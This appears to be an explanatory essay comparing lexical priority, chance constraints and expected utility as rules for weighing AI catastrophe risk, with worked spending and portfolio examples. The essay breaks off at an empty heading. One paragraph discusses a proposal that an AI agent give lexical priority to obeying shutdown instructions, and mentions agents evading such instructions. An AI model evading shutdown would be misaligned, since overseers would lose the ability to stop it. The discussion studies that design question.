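# Survival-first decision rules applied to AI catastrophe

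## What survival-first rules say

A survival-first rule puts avoiding ruin ahead of other goals, or makes it a condition a plan must meet before anyone weighs the plan's other merits. Ruin is an irreversible loss, such as bankruptcy for an investor, collapse for a building or extinction for a species. Investors, engineers and conservation biologists have used such rules for decades, and people now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, is one example. The rest of its title describes all other efforts at resilience as meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

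An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Definitions vary slightly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, Gan (2026) counts only the irreversible loss of control. A much-cited survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Both definitions require permanence, so a disaster that kills many people but leaves the rest free to rebuild, however terrible, is not ruin in this sense.

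Permanence is also why survival seems to deserve special treatment. Most mistakes can be corrected later. A government that sets a tax too high, for example, can lower it the next year. But if a mistake leads to extinction, nobody is left to correct it or learn from it. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that regulators have to estimate such dangers in advance, because checking results afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

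An AI catastrophe could end all later choices, which is a good argument for caution but does not show that survival should come before everything else. Death ends all of a person's later choices too, and people still drive to work and take dangerous jobs for better pay. Economists use such behaviour to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. This value is large but finite. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a study of how to specify goals for AI agents, defines an event as "terminal" if nothing that happens later can affect the value of the outcome. Such an event can be good, bad or indifferent, so ranking one below every alternative, however small its probability, requires a further assumption.

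### Three rules, one line each

Write x for an option, p(x) for the probability of catastrophe under that option, and v(x) for how good life is if the catastrophe does not happen. The three rules are then:

- Lexical priority: lex max (1 − p(x), v(x))
- Chance constraint: max v(x), subject to p(x) ≤ δ
- Expected utility: max (1 − p(x)) · v(x)

"Lex max" ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, first by their chance of survival and then by v(x), but only if those chances are exactly equal. Lexical priority therefore violates continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A chance constraint sets a limit δ on the chance of catastrophe, say 1 percent, discards every option that exceeds it and picks the best remaining option on other grounds. This idea is already familiar in AI policy. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, for example, describes thresholds that state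 how much risk would be too much. Expected utility is the average of the values of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula above is short because it counts the value of catastrophe as zero.

The rules differ in how much risk counts against an option. The expected-utility formula multiplies out to v(x) − p(x)·v(x), so the probability of catastrophe is weighted by the value that would be lost, and a decision-maker can trade it off against other benefits. Under lexical priority, no benefit can justify any increase in that probability. Under a chance constraint, no benefit can justify exceeding the limit, and risk below the limit does not count.

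Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who wants a short route to a target on the far side of a dangerous area. Under lexical priority, the traveller goes around the area, however long the detour. Under a fixed penalty for risk, the traveller cuts through part of the area to save distance. A chance constraint can produce either route, depending on the chosen δ.

### A society choosing how much to spend

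A small worked example shows how far apart the rules can be. A society spends a share s of one year's income on safety and consumes the rest. It can spend at most 80 percent, because people need the remaining 20 percent to stay alive. The probability of catastrophe is

p(s) = p0 · exp(−ks)

where p0 is the risk with no spending and k measures how well the spending works. At k = 20, every 3.5 percent of income halves the risk. At k = 2, halving it takes about 35 percent.

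If the society survives, the value of its future is

v(s) = 125 + ln(1 − s)

measured in years of ordinary consumption. The logarithm makes small sacrifices cheap and large ones expensive: giving up 10 percent of a year's income costs about 0.11 years of consumption, and giving up 80 percent costs 1.61. The figure of 125 is close to one in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an economic model with a similar exponential risk curve. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption, and Jones arrives at about 120 after discounting and allowing for the years that pass before the danger arrives.

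Under expected utility the society maximises (1 − p)(125 + ln(1 − s)). It should keep spending until the next bit of safety is worth exactly what it costs:

k · p(s) · (125 + ln(1 − s)) = (1 − p(s)) / (1 − s)

The left side is the value of the risk removed, and the right side is the consumption given up, weighted by the chance that anyone survives. As s rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so they are equal at no more than one value of s. If the right side is larger at s = 0, the society should spend nothing. If the left side is larger at s = 80 percent, it should spend all it can.

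*Case A: a 10 percent risk that spending reduces easily (p0 = 10%, k = 20).* Under lexical priority, the society spends the full 80 percent because more spending always lowers the risk a little further. A 1 percent chance constraint requires 0.10 · exp(−20s) ≤ 0.01, which gives s ≥ ln(10)/20, or 11.5 percent. The society spends no more than that because life is better with more consumption. For expected utility, at s = 26 percent the risk is 0.055 percent, the left side of the balance is 1.38 and the right side is 1.35. The two sides are equal at 26.1 percent, so the society spends that share.

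Neither survival-first answer looks good next to that one. At 11.5 percent, one more percentage point of income would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.82 percent, which is worth about twenty times what it costs. The 1 percent limit makes the society stop anyway. Going on from 26 to 80 percent has the opposite fault: it removes a leftover risk of 0.054 percent at about nineteen times what the removal is worth. (A society that used expected utility to choose among the permitted options would also land on 26 percent, but then the limit would be doing no work.)

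In Case B, the starting risk is tiny (p0 = 0.01%, k = 20). It is already below 1 percent, so the society spends nothing under the chance constraint. It also spends nothing under expected utility. At s = 0 the left side is 20 × 0.0001 × 125 = 0.25 and the right side is about 1, so the first unit of safety costs about four times what it is worth. Spending would only start to be worthwhile at a starting risk of about 0.04 percent. Under lexical priority the society still gives up 80 percent of its income. This loses the equivalent of 1.61 years of consumption to remove a risk worth 0.0125 years, or about 130 times the benefit. The society would spend the same amount on a risk of one in a trillion, because the ranking depends only on whether more spending lowers the risk.

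The chance constraint and expected utility agree in Case B partly by luck. If the starting risk rises to 0.9 percent, the constraint still requires no spending, while expected utility calls for spending about 15 percent of income.

*Case C: a huge risk that spending barely reduces (p0 = 50%, k = 2).* Lexical priority again sets spending at 80 percent of a year's income, which lowers the risk to 0.5 · exp(−1.6), or 10.1 percent, the lowest achievable level. Getting to 1 percent would take ln(50)/2, or 196 percent of a year's income, so no option satisfies the chance constraint in this case, the most dangerous of the three. A society could choose the safest available option whenever none qualifies, but that amounts to switching to lexical priority. Expected utility also gives 80 percent. The left side of the balance is then 24.9 and the right side 4.5, so the rule favors spending more, and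 without the subsistence limit it would give about 95 percent.

| Starting point | Lexical priority | 1% chance constraint | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: p0 = 10%, k = 20 | 80% (risk left: 1 in 89 million) | 11.5% (1%) | 26% (0.05%) |
| Case B: p0 = 0.01%, k = 20 | 80% (1 in 89 billion) | 0 (0.01%) | 0 (0.01%) |
| Case C: p0 = 50%, k = 2 | 80% (10.1%) | no permitted option | 80% (10.1%) |

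The answers in the first column are all the same because lexical priority depends on whether spending raises or lowers the risk, not on how large the risk is or how much it changes.

### Fanaticism

In Case C, ordinary expected utility recommends giving up four fifths of a year's income. That sounds fanatical, but whether it is depends on the definition. Philosophers of risk define fanaticism as a willingness to give up a large, certain good for an arbitrarily small change in the probability of some outcome. The usual example involves a gain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares a guarantee of modest value with a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value, and argues that the gamble is better because refusing it leads to worse problems.

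The version of fanaticism that applies to AI catastrophe concerns losses rather than gains. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines this negative fanaticism as the view that, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that it is better to accept the smaller loss for certain than to risk the larger one at that probability. Russell is not persuaded by either of the two arguments he examines, and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

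A practical way to tell lexical priority from expected utility is to keep the sacrifice and the disaster fixed and lower the probability. In the example, giving up 80 percent of income is equivalent to losing 1.61 of 125 years of consumption, so expected utility supports the sacrifice only if it removes a risk of about 1.3 percent or more. In Case C it removes 40 percentage points of risk, which easily justifies the sacrifice, but the same society would refuse to spend as much against a risk of 1 percent. Lexical priority requires the full sacrifice however small the probability, even if the disaster stays the same size. This makes it even more demanding than Russell's definition, which lets the disaster grow as its probability shrinks.

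Expected utility avoids fanaticism here only because 125 is a modest number. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the floor drops towards zero. Russell cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on which cutting existential risk by one part in a trillion trillion would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument from future generations goes too far, because it implies reducing the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on reducing catastrophic risk than governments do. Whether expected utility is fanatical therefore depends on the values someone puts into it, whereas lexical priority is fanatical whatever the values are.

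### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly, though for a different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists individual estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer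 Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI Futures Project uses 75 percent in a worked example of development at full speed. All of these numbers are judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess", and the economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who find the question too tangled make up a number.

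All three starting risks in the example, 0.01, 10 and 50 percent, fall inside the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers. The comparison is inexact, because a respondent's figure presumably allows for whatever safety work that person expects, while p0 is the risk with none. The other unknown, k, is even less certain. Researchers have opinions about the size of the danger, but as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

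## Giving survival absolute priority

Nobody knows the value of k, but it hardly matters under lexical priority, because the society in the example gives up 80 percent of its income for any k above zero. This appeals to anyone who has only vague probabilities. But lexical priority requires giving up one of the four axioms behind expected utility, and without that axiom there is no way to decide that a small gain in safety is too expensive.

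### The missing axiom

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of a single number, utility. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
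- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. The coin may be biased.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Lexical priority satisfies the first three axioms and violates the fourth, continuity. Let A be a rich future, B a slightly poorer one and C an AI catastrophe. Continuity requires that there be some probability of catastrophe, perhaps a tiny one, at which a gamble between A and C is as good as getting B for certain. Under lexical priority there is no such probability, because the gamble is worse than B if it carries any chance of catastrophe and better than B if it carries none.

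People disagree about whether violating continuity is a fault. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports a suspicion that economists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. But some everyday behaviour does fit the axiom. In an example from *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025), many people would drive to a pharmacy for a friend with a headache, even though the drive has a tiny chance of killing an innocent person.

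### Utilities as lists

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, without assuming continuity, each lottery has a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. These lists are ranked in dictionary order, as options are under lexical priority. Nakamura (2000) notes in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that the list can be infinitely long in Hausner's general theorem. With a finite number n of possible outcomes, it needs at most n − 1 entries.

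Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the list of utilities comes from. They treat each lottery as a point in space and, for every pair of lotteries, draw an arrow from the worse to the better. Because of independence, the arrows fill out a cone. There is then a plane such that every arrow points to one side of it or lies within it. The direction at right angles to the plane gives the first utility. Arrows within the plane are comparisons on which the first utility ties, so repeating the procedure inside the plane produces a second utility. Each round uses up a dimension, so the list ends. If continuity holds, no arrows remain after the first round and one utility is enough.

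Nothing in Hausner's theorem puts survival at the top of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues add that with an axiom they call Safety First. For any two lotteries p and q that contain no catastrophe, and any ε above zero,

ε · catastrophe + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q

They keep continuity for comparisons among safe outcomes, and prove that two entries are then enough:

u(safe outcome) = (0, value of that outcome)

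u(catastrophe) = (−1, 0)

Averaging over a lottery gives a first entry equal to the probability of safety minus one. The second entry represents expected utility given safety. (Strictly, it is that figure multiplied by the probability of safety, but the second entry only counts between options with the same probability of safety, so the multiplier changes nothing.)

Suppose a prosperous future is worth 10 and a stagnant one 2. Policy A has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if people survive, they have a three in four chance of prosperity. Survivors can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so A's list is (−0.1, 7.2). Policy B has the same risk but guarantees stagnation for survivors, so its list is (−0.1, 1.8). The first entries tie, and A ranks higher on the second. Policy C also guarantees stagnation, but its risk is 9.999 percent. Its list is (−0.09999, 1.8), so C beats A. Choosing C over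 A lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 and reduces what survivors can expect from 8 to 2.

The zero in catastrophe's second entry is arbitrary. Replacing it with minus a million would not change any ranking, because options that tie on safety have the same probability of catastrophe. Lexical priority therefore makes it unnecessary to decide how bad extinction is or how much future people's lives count, and it also means that no answer to those questions could change the decision.

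### No price and hardly any ties

If the future is worth 125 years of consumption, as in the earlier example, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth about an hour's consumption under expected utility. Under lexical priority, removing that risk is worth any finite amount of consumption.

The second entry in the list is meant to cover everything else people care about, but it only counts if two options are exactly equally safe. Probabilities can differ by tiny amounts, and two AI policies that differ in anything important, such as their cost or who enforces them, will almost certainly differ in risk by at least one part in a billion. The rule then picks the safer policy regardless of everything else. In the spending example, no two budgets tied, so the value of life after survival never affected the choice.

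Ties in risk are common in models because modellers assign the same probability of disaster to several options. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small map on which moving off certain squares carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting square, going left is safer, so the agent gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally risky because the same 0.1 applies to several squares, so the agent goes right and collects more reward. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

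The rule works better when its first goal is either met or not met, with no degrees in between. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should take lexical priority over whatever task an AI agent is doing. An agent either obeys the instruction or evades it. Most ways of doing the task don't involve evasion, so they tie on the first goal and the agent can choose the most useful one. If the agent had to rank its options by the probability that it would obey some future instruction, the ties would disappear, and it might spend all its effort on making sure it could receive the instruction.

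### Penalties, limits and coin tosses

Programmers who want a cautious agent can avoid lexical priority by adding a penalty for risk. The agent then minimises cost + λ · risk, where λ is the weight on risk. This is ordinary expected utility, and it satisfies all four axioms. Raising λ makes the agent more cautious, but it will give up a benefit b to avoid an extra risk Δ only if λ exceeds b/Δ. For example, it will give up 1.61 years of consumption to remove a one in a million risk only if λ exceeds 1.61 million years. For a one in a billion risk, λ must be a thousand times larger. Because Δ can be arbitrarily small, no single λ is large enough for every case, so the agent never gives safety lexical priority.

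A chance constraint departs further from expected utility than a lexical rule does. Shakerinava and colleagues compare agents that act step by step in an environment with finitely many states. Under a condition much like ordinary discounting of later rewards, a lexical agent always has a fixed policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting point. A constrained agent may have to randomise, and its best fixed policy may depend on where it starts, because chance constraints violate independence as well as continuity.

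For example, suppose the limit is 1 percent, and a developer can either hold back an AI system, with no risk and no benefit, or release it, with a 2 percent risk and a large benefit. The limit rules out release, so holding back is better. But the developer could also toss a coin and release the system only on heads. The overall risk is then exactly 1 percent, which the limit allows, and the expected benefit is about half that of release. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above holding back, and holding back above release. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two options to rank between them.

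Lexical priority is therefore the more coherent of the two survival-first rules, but its coherence doesn't justify spending 80 percent of income on a one in a trillion risk. The coin toss also shows a practical gap in risk limits, which are easy to dodge unless the regulator applies them to the release itself, after the toss.

### Whether irreversibility forces the ranking

Most defenders of lexical priority treat it as a preference that people may or may not have. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that it follows from irreversible failure itself. After failure the game is over and there are no more payoffs. A modeller can still write in a number for failure, such as zero or a large penalty, but the number is an addition from outside, and different numbers produce different rankings. Kirk therefore looks for a ranking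 that does not depend on it, and sets three conditions:

- The ranking stays the same whatever payoffs a modeller assigns after failure.
- Two strategies rank equally if each offers some chance of survival and survivors have the same prospects under both.
- Among strategies with the same chance of survival at every date, the one with the higher expected utility given survival is better.

Kirk concludes that any such ranking must put survival first, but the three conditions do not establish this. A rule that ignores the chance of survival and ranks strategies only by how well survivors fare would meet all three. The second condition requires a strategy with a 90 percent chance of survival to rank equally with one that has a 10 percent chance if survivors fare equally well, which contradicts lexical priority. Survival comes first only if someone adds an assumption that it does, which makes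 its priority a preference after all.

Kirk is right that the game itself contains no payoff for failure, but a number for failure need not be arbitrary, because people alive now can say how much they would give up to avoid dying. Kirk's own ranking compares the chance of surviving the first period, then the second, and so on, and stops at the first difference. This has the odd effect of ranking a strategy that is one in a billion safer this year above one that is far safer for the rest of the century.

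### The precautionary principle as a lexical rule

The best-developed defence of lexical priority comes from environmental policy. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage, but the principle does not specify how much they should do. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) examines a proposal by the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches to turn the principle into an exact rule. Their rule has the same two levels as the Safety First theorem, with ordinary costs and benefits on the second.

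A lexical version of the precautionary principle avoids an earlier objection because it allows no trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Most defenders of the principle as a decision rule allow some of these trade-offs to avoid sounding absolutist. Stefánsson argued in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that, given a modest assumption about such trade-offs, the principle either produces intransitive choices or gives conflicting advice about a whole and its parts. For example, it might permit each chemical in a set but forbid the set.

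Bartha and DesRoches defend a lexical rule on practical grounds, without insisting that catastrophe really is infinitely worse than everything else. When probabilities and values are too uncertain for a standard calculation, people still have to act, and the rule gives them a simple reason for precaution. Daniel Steel and Bartha likewise call it a "sufficiently good approximation". In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) they extend the model to several catastrophes that compete for the same money. If any one of them would end everything, the rule is to minimise the probability that one happens, so the money goes wherever it cuts that probability most. Giving survival absolute priority therefore doesn't mean giving AI safety absolute priority, since a society might do better to spend its next billion on preventing pandemics.

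This defence has some merit, because a lexical rule needs only a ranking of options by safety, while expected utility needs more. But for AI, people often dispute the ranking itself. Those who agree about the size of the danger can disagree about whether a pause in one country would reduce it or let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. A lexical rule gives no guidance if nobody can tell which option is safer. If one option is clearly much safer without too great a sacrifice, maximising expected utility usually leads to the same choice.

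Stefánsson's main objection is that a survival-first rule makes too much depend on the line between catastrophes and everything else. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. It counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1. The economic gain from staying open seems worth it. Then the country's least reliable expert predicts x. Because he might be right, the rule now forbids staying open, however large the economic gain, though one extra patient cannot matter that much. A defender could reply that x − 1 is the number of beds, but even then the outcomes differ by only one patient without a bed.

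Extinction seems to avoid this problem because it either happens or does not, which Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument. But the definition of AI catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of human control, which comes in degrees. People could lose control of some institutions and keep control of others, or keep a formal veto that they never dare to use. Anyone who applies a lexical rule has to say how much loss of control counts as a catastrophe, and a slight difference near that threshold then determines whether the rule calls for ordinary cost-benefit analysis or unlimited sacrifice.

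Even when extinction is the only catastrophe considered, tiny changes in probability have huge effects. Before the physics laboratory CERN tested its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead. But he also thinks nobody could be completely certain the critics were wrong, so their arguments should have slightly raised the probability of disaster. Under lexical priority, even that small increase is enough to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits. Stefánsson suspects that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept this. He also allows that using their rule may work better in practice than attempting a full calculation with made-up numbers.

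### Smith's repairs

Smith tries to keep lexical priority while allowing the drive to the pharmacy. Making a death infinitely bad would put lives above headaches, but it would also make every risk of death equally bad, because any positive probability times infinity is infinity. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but carry a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a 0.000001 percent risk of a fatal reaction. If a death is infinitely bad, she may prescribe any of them. With lists of utilities, she has to choose the safest, as she should.

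Lists alone still forbid the drive, because any risk of a death outranks any number of headaches. Smith therefore adds a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker may ignore an outcome. For Smith, headaches start to matter once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, and those precautions can leave a small enough risk in place. Such thresholds can fail when someone divides one risk into many small ones, so Smith defines them by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Stefánsson replies that Smith's measure of abnormality is precise enough to bring back the original problem, in which a trivial difference at the threshold completely changes what the rule recommends.

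Ignoring very unlikely outcomes does little to repair the rule for AI, whichever measure people use, because few published estimates make an AI catastrophe that unlikely. The median researcher's estimate of 5 percent is far above any plausible threshold. If the risk under every available policy is around 5 percent, the threshold excludes none of these risks, and a policy at 4.9999 percent still beats one at 5 percent, however much worse it is in other ways. The problem with ties remains because it comes from small differences between large risks, and the threshold considers only the size of each risk.

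### Bands of tolerance

A more direct repair is to treat nearly equal risks as equal. For example, if the risks of two options are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, the rule would choose the one with the greater benefit; otherwise, it would choose the safer one. This would restore ties and give other goals some influence. It also seems reasonable, since nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

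Three options are enough to break it:

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Benefit if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 10 |
| B | 1.08% | 20 |
| C | 1.16% | 30 |

B beats A because their risks differ by only 0.08 points and B has the greater benefit. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.16 points, which is outside the band, so A beats C on safety. These preferences are circular, so whichever option a government picks, it prefers another. A government that starts with A would pay something to swap it for B, and something more to swap B for C. It would then pay any price to get back to A, leaving it with the option it started with and less money.

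Fishburn (1976) noted that this can happen whenever people compare options on several qualities and disregard differences that seem too small to matter. Making the band vague does not help. In Stefánsson's version, God offers a government a series of deals, each with a higher national income and a very slightly higher chance of human extinction than the one before. Each deal looks better than the previous one, but the final deal is clearly worse than the first. If the government declares some step too unclear to judge, it is either allowed to choose either deal there, which permits the cycle, or allowed to choose neither, which leaves it with no permitted option.

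Rounding every risk to the nearest 0.1 percent before comparing options makes the preferences transitive again. But 1.049 percent and 1.051 percent then round to different figures, so the safer option has absolute priority, while 1.051 and 1.149 percent count as equal even though the gap is almost fifty times as large. Rounding also violates independence, because a coin toss between a risky option and a safer one can bring the combined risk back below a rounding boundary, just as it did with the 1 percent limit. The rounded rule therefore loses the main formal advantage that lexical priority had over a chance constraint.

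The government could instead measure the band from the safest option available. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an algorithm for lexical agents that similarly allows each goal some slack. In the table, the safest option is A, so any risk up to 1.10 percent is acceptable and the government chooses B. This rule avoids cycles because it compares all the options at once. But if A drops out, B becomes the safest option, the limit rises to 1.18 percent and the government switches to C. Suppose A is a complete moratorium on advanced AI that no party intends to adopt. The choice between B and C then depends on whether the moratorium stays on the agenda, even though neither policy has anything to do with it, and a lobbyist who wants C only has to get the moratorium withdrawn.

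## Safety first in portfolio choice

A fixed limit on the chance of failure does not depend on which other options are being considered. Investors have used such limits, which economists call "safety first" rules, since the 1950s. For an investor, failure usually means a return below some disaster level d, such as a 5 percent loss that would leave a firm unable to pay its debts. The faults of these rules are easier to see in investing than in decisions about extinction, because investors have data on past returns and can measure their losses.

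### Three criteria

Let R be the return on a portfolio over a year, m its mean and σ its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Three economists proposed three rules:

- Roy (1952): min P(R < d)
- Telser (1955): max m, subject to P(R < d) ≤ δ
- Kataoka (1963): max d, subject to P(R < d) ≤ δ

Roy's investor chooses a disaster level and makes a return below it as unlikely as possible. This is lexical priority with only the top level, so a higher expected return counts only if it makes disaster less likely. Telser's (1955) rule, in *Safety First and Hedging*, maximises expected return subject to a chance constraint, which limits the probability of disaster. *Utility concept applied to the theory of insurance* describes a similar rule in the classical theory of insurance, where a company chooses the reinsurance that maximises expected profit while keeping the probability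 of ruin under a limit. Kataoka's investor fixes only the probability of a shortfall, δ, and chooses the portfolio with the highest floor that the return will meet with probability 1 − δ.

Roy wanted a rule that works without knowing the exact distribution of returns, so he used Chebyshev's inequality. It states that any random quantity lands k or more standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². A return can only fall below d by landing at least m − d below its mean, which is (m − d)/σ standard deviations. Therefore, as long as m is greater than d,

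P(R < d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)²

The investor makes this bound as small as possible by maximising (m − d)/σ. If returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the exact probability is

P(R < d) = Φ((d − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Maximising (m − d)/σ minimises this too. If d is the interest rate on a safe asset, the ratio is the Sharpe ratio, which fund managers still use to compare portfolios.

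### One investor, three portfolios

Suppose an investor can divide her money between a bond fund, with a mean return of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percent, and a share fund, with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The returns are normal and independent of each other. If she puts a fraction w in shares, then in percent

m = 4 + 6w

σ² = 25(1 − w)² + 400w²

If disaster means a loss of 5 percent or more, its probability is Φ(−9/5), or 3.6 percent, with bonds alone and 22.7 percent with shares alone. Adding a small amount of shares to the bonds makes her safer, because the two funds rarely do badly together. Under Roy's rule she maximises (9 + 6w)/σ, so she puts 9.4 percent of her money in shares.

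Under Telser's rule with δ at 5 percent, the investor needs m − 1.645σ to be at least −5, because a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5 percent of the time. The largest w that satisfies this is 26.4 percent. Under Kataoka's rule with the same δ, she maximizes m − 1.645σ by putting 10.1 percent in shares.

| Rule | Share fund | Mean return | Chance of losing over 5% | Floor met 95% of the time |
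|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy, d = −5% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 2.6% | −3.5% |
| Telser, d = −5%, δ = 5% | 26.4% | 5.6% | 5.0% | −5.0% |
| Kataoka, δ = 5% | 10.1% | 4.6% | 2.6% | −3.5% |

Telser's investor uses her whole risk allowance, almost doubling the chance of disaster for one more percentage point of return. That may be a good trade, but Roy's investor would refuse it however much return it added. If Telser's investor lowered δ to 2 percent, she would have no permitted portfolio, because every mix of the two funds has at least a 2.6 percent chance of disaster.

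Chebyshev's bound on the chance of disaster for Roy's portfolio is 26 percent, ten times the 2.6 percent chance under normal returns. Both methods lead to the same portfolio here, but an investor who also has to decide whether 2.6 percent is safe enough needs to know the shape of the distribution. The shape can also change the ranking of portfolios. *Safety Third* (Pav 2015) finds that Roy's investor does not always like positive skew, meaning a small chance of a very large gain. Her attitude depends on her time horizon, the expected return and the disaster level. For example, an asset that nearly always returns 1 percent and occasionally doubles never falls below a disaster level of zero, but nearly always falls below one of 2 percent.

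### Gambling when behind

In the example, every portfolio has a mean m above the disaster level d, so (d − m)/σ is negative. A smaller σ makes it more negative, which reduces the probability of failure, so Roy's investor looks for low variance. If m were below d, (d − m)/σ would be positive, and she would look for high variance because a larger σ would bring it down towards zero.

Suppose the disaster level is a return of 5 percent, perhaps because a pension fund has promised its members that much. A safe bond that pays 3 percent is certain to fall short. A gamble with a mean return of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 percent falls short with probability Φ(5/40), or 55 percent. Roy's rule therefore selects the gamble, even though it has a lower mean and a 31 percent chance of losing more than a fifth of the fund. Among gambles with a mean of 0, the rule selects the one with the largest standard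 deviation, because the probability of falling short declines toward 50 percent as the standard deviation grows.

Telser's and Kataoka's rules avoid this mistake. Kataoka's rule subtracts a multiple of σ from the mean, so extra variance always counts against a portfolio. If every asset has a mean below d, every portfolio fails more than half the time, so Telser's rule permits none at any sensible δ. But if an investor using Telser's rule falls back on the safest portfolio when none qualifies, as the society in Case C could, she is following Roy's rule when that rule can favour gambling.

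Most of the evidence suggests that people don't behave this way. Binswanger (1981), in *Attitudes Toward Risk*, reports on games that villagers in India played for real money. The expected prize in the largest game was more than an unskilled worker's monthly income. Players chose one of several options and then tossed a coin. The safest option paid 50 rupees whatever happened, and the riskiest paid 200 or nothing. Under Roy's rule, anyone with a target of 195 rupees should choose the riskiest option, because no other can reach the target. Only one of the 118 household heads who played at these stakes chose it.

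The safest option also attracted few players, at most 2.5 percent. Kataoka's rule requires that option for any δ below one half, because it has the highest bad-luck payoff. Most people chose something in between. Roy's rule can explain intermediate choices if people have suitable targets, so Binswanger compared games at different stakes. When the prizes were a hundredth as large, fewer than 8 percent chose the two most cautious options, which under Roy's rule implies that most people had targets between half a rupee and two rupees. With targets that low, nearly every option in the large game is equally safe, so the rule predicts that more than a quarter of players would choose the two most cautious ones, but only 7.6 percent did.

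This is good evidence against safety-first behaviour within the games, but weaker evidence about livelihoods. A family's survival depends on its total income, so a player who needs a certain income for the year has no reason to set a separate target for a coin toss. Binswanger could not test for a target for total income as sharply, because he did not know the players' other income. If players had such a target, the poorest, who were most likely to be short of what they needed, would probably have taken more risk in the small games than the rich, but the rich took more.

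### The size of the loss

Another fault of Roy's rule is that it ignores how far a loss goes past the disaster level d, which matters even when the mean is comfortably above d. Suppose d is a loss of 20 percent, and two investments earn the same return in ordinary years. One has a 1 percent chance of losing 21 percent, and the other has a 0.9 percent chance of losing everything. Roy's rule ranks the second investment higher because it falls below d slightly less often.

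The average loss from these bad outcomes is 0.21 percentage points for the milder investment and 0.9 for the ruinous one. If only the part of the loss beyond 20 percent does harm, the averages are 0.01 and 0.72, a much wider relative gap. Telser's rule with a 0.95 percent cap on the probability of disaster would also select the ruinous investment, since the cap excludes the milder one. With a cap of 1 percent, both are acceptable and the investor takes whichever has the higher expected return, so a slightly better yield in good years is enough to make her choose the ruinous one.

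### Investors with a Value-at-Risk limit

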